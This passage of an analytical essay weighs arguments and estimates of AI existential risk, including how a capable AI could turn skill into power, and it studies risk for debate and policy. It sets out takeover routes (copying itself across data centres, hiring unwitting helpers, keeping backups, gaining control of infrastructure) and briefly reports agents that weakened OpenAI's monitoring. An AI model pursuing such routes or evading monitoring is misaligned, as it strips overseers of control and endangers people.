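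The findings so far support the view that present methods, by default, produce systems that mostly do what people ask but occasionally do something else, in ways their developers didn't predict and can't fully explain. There is much less evidence that these methods produce a lasting drive to gain power. MIRI's claim that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals therefore goes well beyond the evidence from current models, because it assumes that such errors will persist or get worse once systems can resist correction. If the errors became steadily rarer over several generations of increasingly capable models, that would be some evidence against MIRI's view, but OpenAI's models in 2026 showed no such trend.

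## Could a far more capable system really end or overpower humanity?

A system whose goals conflict with people's interests is dangerous only if it has the power to pursue those goals. Even a system far better than people at most cognitive work would start out with no property and no body, in a world where people run the power stations, factories and armies. To prevail, it would have to turn its capability into power, and it would need much more power to kill everyone than to gain control.

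### Turning capability into power

To overpower humanity, a system would need resources, a way to act on the physical world, human helpers, and enough time, and its opponents would have to fail to stop it. Resources are probably the easiest of these to get, because companies already pay for the work AI does well, and money buys computing power and labour. But a system that outperforms people earns less once many equally capable systems compete for the same business.

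Until robots improve, most physical work will need people. An AI could hire them, since people often work for pay without knowing who the final customer is, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that it could also win supporters. But a plan that involves many people is hard to keep secret. If each helper has a 1% chance per month of giving the plan away, ten helpers will keep it secret for six months about 55% of the time, while a hundred helpers will keep it secret for a year less than once in 100,000 attempts. Dividing the work so that no helper understood the plan would reduce this risk but make mistakes harder to catch.

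A machine's clearest advantages are speed and copying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that human expertise takes years to acquire and can't be copied, whereas a trained AI system can be duplicated for the cost of the computing power. A thousand copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much work as 42,000 people with 40-hour weeks. But they would still have to wait for deliveries, building work and experiments, and they would need many specialised chips, most of them in data centres that people can disconnect.

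Disconnecting them might be very disruptive, though. Vox notes that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue system that had copied itself widely could mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Officials would also have to work out what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many thought that present capabilities for responding would be insufficient. The exercise is some evidence that a government would lose time arguing about who had attacked it, but not that rogue agents could spread widely,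 because the scenario assumed that they already had.

### How far can skill make up for a handicap?

Chess gives a rough idea of what a more skilful player can do with fewer resources. Players have ratings on the Elo scale, and someone whose rating is d points above an opponent's can expect a score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If the stronger player gives up pieces until the two score equally, the handicap has cancelled the whole lead.

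In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1,100, played the chess engine Stockfish, rated 3,549, with Stockfish missing some of its pieces. The Elo formula gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game between them. Titotal won about 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without two bishops, and about 90% when it started without its queen. Two bishops were therefore worth about 2,450 rating points, which suggests that a moderate advantage in material can offset an enormous advantage in skill.

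But Stockfish isn't built for such games. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at large odds, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, even if that means sacrificing more pawns. Programmers outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its engine, which learned by playing against itself, for handicap games, and their versions do far better. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post by one of their human opponents, compares playing against them to playing chess while tired. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

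| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses for Leela |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses for Leela |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | International masters and grandmasters | One player won the challenge, by 20 to 14 |

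In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The formula converts that to a lead of 155 rating points, so Leela played like a person rated 2,321 despite starting a rook down. In the fast games, its performance rating was 2,909. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference of nearly 600 points is probably mostly due to people playing better when they have time to think. Even with that time, they had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%.

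*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicted that a grandmaster rated 2,500 would reliably crush the chess engine AlphaZero if it started without its queen, which the paper estimated would cut the engine's rating from 3,500 to about 1,500. But in fast games against Leela, a similar engine, playing without its queen, people need nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even. The paper's estimate may still hold for slow games, but it was several hundred points too low for fast ones.

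All this is weak evidence about the real world. Chess gives a machine the same advantages as Go, including easy practice. The Leela handicap bots had played over a million games by December 2025, whereas a system trying to seize power might not get a second attempt. Its opponents could change the rules, consult other AI systems or cut off the electricity. Parts of the world, such as next year's weather, are also unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is, so a long plan needs a margin for error, which usually requires resources.

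Other differences between chess and a real conflict favour the machine. A chess engine can't hide the fact that it is an opponent, gather extra pieces before the game starts or persuade the other side's pieces to defect. There is also no way to work out how many rooks people's factories and soldiers are worth, so chess can't be used to measure people's real advantage. Slowing a conflict down should help the side that thinks more slowly, and this is the lesson from chess most likely to carry over.

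### The checkpoints argument

Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made a detailed case against extinction by a rogue AI in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but they think it would have to overcome many physical constraints before it could threaten humanity. They argue that each constraint would give people a chance to see the danger and act.

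They argue from biology that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. In their view, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy and chips. It can't physically hunt people, though it could kill many of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on what people build. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people, as people need oxygen-producing plants, and so would try to preserve humanity.

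Richards and colleagues also deny that the more intelligent species always wins. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated three quarters of all species. This example is a good answer to the gorilla analogy, but it is also a problem for their own conclusion, because the plants had no intelligence, hostility or plan.

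Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, people's control over the resources it needs, the full automation of the economy, its access to weapons, and people's ability to shut it down.
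3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people are able to prevent the threat.

It is hard to deny that people can intervene while they can still decline to build the system. Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer": "don't build one." But this is reassuring only if people will intervene in time, which requires them to recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and agree on what to do.

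Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, even for checkpoints before superintelligence, which they consider more promising. Developers can't reliably predict which abilities a new model will have, and competition gives them a reason to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, although it is much easier for one company to withhold one model than for every company to stop.

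Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI were trying to exterminate them, and turn off its computers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would expect this. It could make money in financial markets, shape public opinion, break into computer networks and keep backups in many places. That is a fair answer to Schmidt, but most of these methods work only while human society keeps running. They might let a superintelligence make people serve it, but that doesn't mean it could do without them. The reply also relies on defining superintelligence as far beyond people in virtually every domain, including planning and manipulation. It is much less convincing for a system that is brilliant at mathematics but erratic over long plans.

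### How long will machines need people?

Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence might decide to kill people if machines could run mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making by themselves. In 2023 they thought such automation unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. Cotra's main milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) is a similar threshold, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Those systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their chips, their power supply and the robots that did the repairs. Cotra thinks this is plausibly 5 to 10 years away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates that estimate with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and believes AI might never become self-sufficient. One issue in their debate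 is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down.

Once machines could do every job, their industry might grow very fast. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The industrial explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories that build more robot factories, though the most recent doubling in the world's robots took six years. If automated industry began at a thousandth of the size it needed, it would have to double about ten times, which would take ten years at the faster rate and sixty at the slower one. The faster rate applies only when no step in the chain needs people. It is not evidence of how soon industry will reach that point, and tidying a house is still hard for robots.

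While machines still depend on people, that dependence offers less protection than Richards and colleagues suggest. It gives an AI a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge, much as people depend on plants but control them through farming. Dependence also deters only those who care what happens afterwards, so it wouldn't deter a human group that wanted to destroy everyone or an AI that could achieve its goal before its hardware failed.

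### Could anything kill everyone?

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* assesses whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Extinction is a demanding standard because a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

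The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it couldn't rule out extinction in the other two cases. Every scenario would be immensely hard to carry out, and none could happen by accident. The AI would need all of the following:

- an objective that involved human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
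- the ability to keep going without people

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. The report is a strong argument against the view that extinction would be easy to cause. But it also gives some support to the weak threat premise, and the researchers who wrote it began as sceptics.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. This comparison understates what conquest takes, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening further bombing. The death toll shows that Germany had to use little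 of its force, but it isn't good evidence of how much force it needed to have. Still, the reply identifies a real gap in RAND's analysis. An AI that wanted only control wouldn't need extinction as an objective and could keep people alive to run its power stations, which removes two of RAND's four conditions. If its control lasted, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

### Five classes of extinction

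RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident conflicts with *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios in which AI contributes to killing all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing, and illustrate each class with a story.

| Who intends to kill? | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines become the main workers, consumers and voters, and farmland gradually goes over to their use until people starve. |
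| States | Automated defences respond to each other's attacks faster than leaders can stop them. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies and governments go to war. |
| Individuals | A small group rehearses a global attack in simulated worlds. |
| An AI system | AI systems win power with the help of many people, then dispose of them once robots can run the economy. |

Each scenario goes into the first class that fits, so the classes cover every case without overlapping. This follows from logic alone and doesn't show how probable any of them is. Some of the dates look too early, such as humanoid robots being commonplace from 2027 and dominating the workforce from 2030.

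The classification is still useful because only the last class requires an AI that intends to kill, so proving that AI would never want to harm people would not rule out the other four. However, four of the five stories, all except the one about individuals, rely on extensive automation of industry, which Richards and colleagues expect to take the longest. The disagreement with RAND is partly about what counts as a means of extinction. RAND looked for ways to kill everyone through known kinds of disaster, whereas in the first story people die over several years because they no longer have the economic or political power to keep their land.

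AI's growing role in infrastructure makes some of these stories more plausible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategy as increasingly autonomous agents enter complex economic, technical and social systems. An AI that already manages a power grid doesn't have to break into it. Its operators can still switch it off, but without a backup they would have no way to manage the grid, so they may hesitate to act on an ambiguous warning.

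### Extinction and disempowerment

Many discussions combine extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show how much of the risk respondents assigned to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use "existential risk" mainly for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and asks what would separate each from a severe but recoverable disaster.

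Disempowering humanity would take much less force than causing its extinction. Unlike extinction, though, it would last only as long as the AI system kept its power, because people who have lost control may win it back. Human dictatorships end when rulers die, soldiers change sides or the economy fails. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A machine government that still needed human workers would have some of the same weaknesses, while one that could maintain itself might have none of them.

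### Losing control without an enemy

In popular accounts, such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a rogue AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any system trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function. The influence people get from this dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

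In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee mainly because they have work that someone will pay for. If AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, Kulveit and colleagues expect events to follow roughly this course:

1. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
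2. Less income goes to workers, so production follows people's wants less closely.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people's spending makes up 95% of an economy and grows by 3% a year, while machines' own activities make up 5% and grow by 30% a year. After 20 years, people would be spending 81% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 15%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

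Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty for this reason. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government, so these countries are a better example of relative disempowerment. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has kept both its prosperity and its political rights, so the institutions a country already has matter a great deal. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

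The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise, and come into conflict, and different countries take different paths. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to spend money fighting that resistance, and they expect pressure in one part of society to weaken defences in another.

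Jedlička is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. Resistance would work best early on, since a strike is effective only while an employer needs the strikers, but that is also when people would have the least reason to resist. Conflict could also make the decline worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

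People's current reliance on chatbots isn't much evidence that AI has begun to disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, notes that deferring to an assistant isn't necessarily disempowering, though it can be if it distorts how someone sees reality or what they value. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous agents. During that period, some people would still have influence, though perhaps fewer than now.

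### Which versions of the threat survive?

The objections do very different amounts of damage to the different versions of the threat premise.

| Objection | Rapid extinction | Deliberate takeover by AI | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are numerous and dispersed | Strong | Weak, because control takes far fewer deaths | Irrelevant |
| Machines need human industry | Strong for now | Moderate, because a ruler can keep its workers | Strong for now, because people keep their bargaining power |
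| People can intervene at checkpoints | Moderate | Moderate before superintelligence, weaker after it | Moderate, because there may be no clear alarm |
| Skill can't overcome every handicap | Strong while people control the physical world | Strong while people control the physical world | Weak, because people hand over control themselves |
| AI won't want to harm people | Weak, because people could use AI to kill | Decisive, if true | Irrelevant |
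| Society would resist | Weak, because there is little time | Moderate | Strong early on, weaker later |

Rapid extinction by a rogue AI is the least plausible version of the threat. As long as machines depend on human industry, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, and it would still face the obstacles RAND found. This version becomes much more plausible once machines can maintain themselves, which may be long after they surpass people at most cognitive work.

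A takeover could succeed before that if the system were far ahead in the skills that matter in a conflict, or if people had already put it in charge of enough infrastructure and weapons. Gradual loss of control would require AI to be only slightly better or cheaper than people, but at nearly every job, including the manual work and open-ended judgement at which it is now weakest.

The weak threat premise therefore holds, though the case for it is stronger for disempowerment than for extinction. The strong form, in which a far more capable system probably would end or permanently disempower humanity, depends both on a large gap in ability and on choices that people have yet to make, such as whether to let machines run whole supply chains or command weapons without human approval.

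## How likely is the conclusion, given the premises?

A person can find every premise of an argument probable and still, quite consistently, find the conclusion improbable. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of becoming far more capable than people, and a 20% chance of permanently disempowering them if it does. The chance that both happen is 18%. A longer chain works the same way, with each step conditional on all the steps before it, and the total can never exceed the probability of any single step. Six steps at 90% each give only 53%. To make the conclusion 90% probable, each of the six would have to be about 98% probable.

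### The argument in six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability that each of six premises will be true by 2070 if the earlier ones are.

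| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
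| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total covers permanent disempowerment whether or not people die, so his figure for extinction alone would presumably have been lower.

Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on these numbers. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, thirteen months after he published the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The 5% is one careful person's estimate from before ChatGPT existed, and it is out of date as a statement of his view.

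The AI progress of the past five years bears mainly on his first two premises. Even if both were certain, multiplying his probabilities for the other four would give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or just under 10%. Faster progress can only about double his original figure, unless it also raises the probabilities of the later premises, which it might do by leaving people less time to correct mistakes. Someone who puts the risk at 50% must be much more pessimistic than he was about making such systems safe, keeping unsafe ones out of use, or recovering from the first disasters.

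Recent evidence on those later steps is mixed. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring show that a company will deploy systems with faults it can't explain. But Carlsmith expected early failures and counted them as a reason for hope, since people who have lived through smaller disasters may act in time to prevent larger ones. If the probability is now 95% for each of the first two premises and 50% for the difficulty of building safe systems, and the rest are unchanged, the probability of the conclusion is 11%.

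### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead calculate the risk from their four survival stories: technical plateau, cultural plateau (a ban on the research), alignment and oversight.

They compare humanity's position to a series of biased coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and only four tails in a row mean destruction. If the stories have probabilities t, c, a and o, each given that the earlier ones have failed, then

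P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues work it out for several imaginary people.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
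| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each story nine times the chance of failing that the strong optimist does, so their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Smaller differences also compound. For someone unsure whether each story has a 5% or a 25% chance of succeeding, the paper gives a probability of doom between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

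Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the chance of doom no higher than 5%, there must be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight saves us if the plateaus don't. They call this quite a strong attitude, but it isn't all that strong, since a person who gives alignment an even chance, and oversight an even chance if alignment fails, gets exactly 75%.

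Their time frame matters too, because they ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. If oversight left a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but the risk over the next decade would be 1%. They expect the danger to persist because developers whose systems are safe will be tempted to build more powerful ones. If people learned from experience, and a risk that began at 0.1% a year halved every decade, the total over all time would be about 2%. These figures can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2070.

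### Where multiplying goes wrong

A common mistake is to treat dependent steps as independent. Suppose that aligning AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that disaster requires three separate failures. If alignment is hard, each failure has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who looks at the failures one at a time will give each a 50% chance and multiply to get 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. Once one failure has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance, and if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they give the later ones too low a probability.

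Dependence can also make doom less likely. An AI accident that did $1 trillion of damage would make governments much more willing to restrict the technology, so the chance of a ban in ordinary times is a poor guide to the chance of one after an accident. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which preventing an accident has the opposite effect. In 2030, a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city, so nobody bans further research. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone who estimated the chances of good oversight and of a ban separately would miss that the first can reduce the second.

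People can also make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. A claim with an even chance of being true can be split into ten steps of about 93% each without changing the total. But people hesitate to assign probabilities that high, and if they give each step 80%, the total falls to 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who had already survived four or five stages would surely have had better than even odds at the next.

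Pessimists can do the same thing in reverse by listing things that must all go right. If humanity needed six successes to survive, each with an 80% chance, its chance of surviving would be only 26%.

To check for this, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded it as a series of claims that things would turn out well. He admits that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of his original six premises. Merging steps is also risky, because a single premise such as "AI will escape human control" can hide several things that all have to happen.

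Finally, both methods leave things out. The six premises cover only unintended power-seeking by AI, so they omit a terrorist using an obedient AI and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises alone. If the omitted routes had a 3% chance of causing catastrophe in cases where the power-seeking he describes didn't, a risk of 5% would become about 8%.

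While a chain of premises tends to understate the risk, a list of survival stories tends to overstate it, even when every number is right, because humanity might survive for a reason not on the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention luck and a stable conflict among several hostile AI systems. If such things had a 20% chance of saving humanity after all four stories had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

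### What researchers and forecasters say

Surveys can measure directly how likely people think the conclusion is. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers. Grace's team worded the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in four ways and showed each person two of them. For one version, the median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart add that 59% of those who were pessimistic on balance still gave extremely good outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

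The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half gave at least 10%, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Some of the apparent increase from the earlier median of 5% may come from how Grace's team asked, since 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% under one of the 2023 wordings. Alexander uses the survey to argue against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products, since most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The survey is good evidence against that theory, but weaker evidence that the 10% figure is right.

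*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* may overstate how many researchers are worried, if worried researchers were more likely to answer. In a discussion of the survey, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where they were three times as likely. If 40% of the answers put the risk at 10% or more, the true share of researchers who thought so would then be about 18%, which is much lower but still nearly one in five.

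Other samples show that the estimate depends heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question as the researchers had in 2023, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to ignore the chance of a ban. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because studying the subject makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

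Experienced forecasters have given much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts spent months debating threats to humanity. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters earned their excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years. They also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so they probably expected dangerous systems later than they should have. The experts understood AI better, but many had chosen the field because they were already worried about AI.

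These estimates reached the general public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists his estimate beside those of Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes Neel Nanda's estimate, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) includes that of Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem.

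| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Amodei, Anthropic (in 2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |

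These people aren't all answering the same question. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is far more alarming than a 10% chance that it will ever happen, and things could go very badly without humanity going extinct. Even one person's estimate can depend heavily on the outcome in question. In 2023, Christiano gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but a nearly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

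The survival stories show what the most extreme estimates require. LeCun said in 2024 that the probability of doom was below 0.01%, which means giving each of the four stories about a 90% chance, as the strong optimist does. Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95%, which gives the stories an average chance of little more than 1% each. Neither the evidence on alignment nor the evidence on how governments would react to a disaster justifies nearly that much confidence in either estimate.

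### Moods with decimal points

Pinker thinks such estimates express little more than mood. There is some truth in this, since Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that anyone who finds the question too tangled can just make up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. Her article also shows how easily such an estimate changes when people repeat it. She quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" but then describes his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, only about four years away.

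Carlsmith replies that vague words are worse. In September 2026 Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a warning without a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 30%, and they wouldn't notice that they disagreed. A number based on a mood is no more reliable than the mood, but other people can at least see it and ask for the reasons.

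Pinker also observes that Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction, one in five to one in three, is higher than the chance a betting market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Traders betting on Rubio can learn from many past elections, and they lose money if they misjudge him. People estimating the chance of human extinction have no past cases to learn from, and a market can't reward them for being right because nobody would be alive to collect.

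The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in 2024 and concluded that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases, a well-tested theory such as the one that predicts asteroid orbits, or personal judgement. They argue that extinction by AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and people can't build a record of good judgement about events this rare. A small calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance per decade and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the odds that the second is right rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1.

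The steps before extinction are easier to test. Carlsmith predicts that if his first three premises hold, AI systems seeking power will probably do more than $1 trillion of damage, which people would notice. Forecasters could also bet on how often agents will evade monitoring next year, or on whether governments will restrict training after a serious accident. Forecasters who do well on these questions deserve more trust on the rest. But the last step, from a costly disaster to a permanent one, will always be a matter of judgement.

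A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still makes a judgement about whether it is low enough to accept, because that judgement is implied by either letting companies carry on or stopping them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible advice where such policies exist, but it can't justify a costly measure such as a long pause, which is worthwhile only if the risk is more than negligible.

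The estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. On present evidence, any probability from about 1% to several tens of percent is defensible for permanent human disempowerment this century. Estimates for extinction should be lower, because an AI that took control would have little reason to kill everyone while it still needed human workers.

### How small a risk is worth acting on?

The modest argument from effective altruism calls for precautions if superintelligence has even a 1% chance of arriving within a few years. If it then had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the overall risk of destruction would be 0.1%. Critics say that an argument for acting on probabilities this small is a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God however improbable his existence seems, because the reward would be infinite. The usual objection is that the same reasoning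 supports believing in any number of incompatible gods.

One critic of the modest argument asked whether people should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since it has 1.2 billion followers, many of them scholars, and the stakes would be very large. A defender answered that advanced AI breaks no known law of physics and that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. This is a good answer, though a limited one. Pascal's wager needs no evidence, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe should rise or fall with the evidence about AI.

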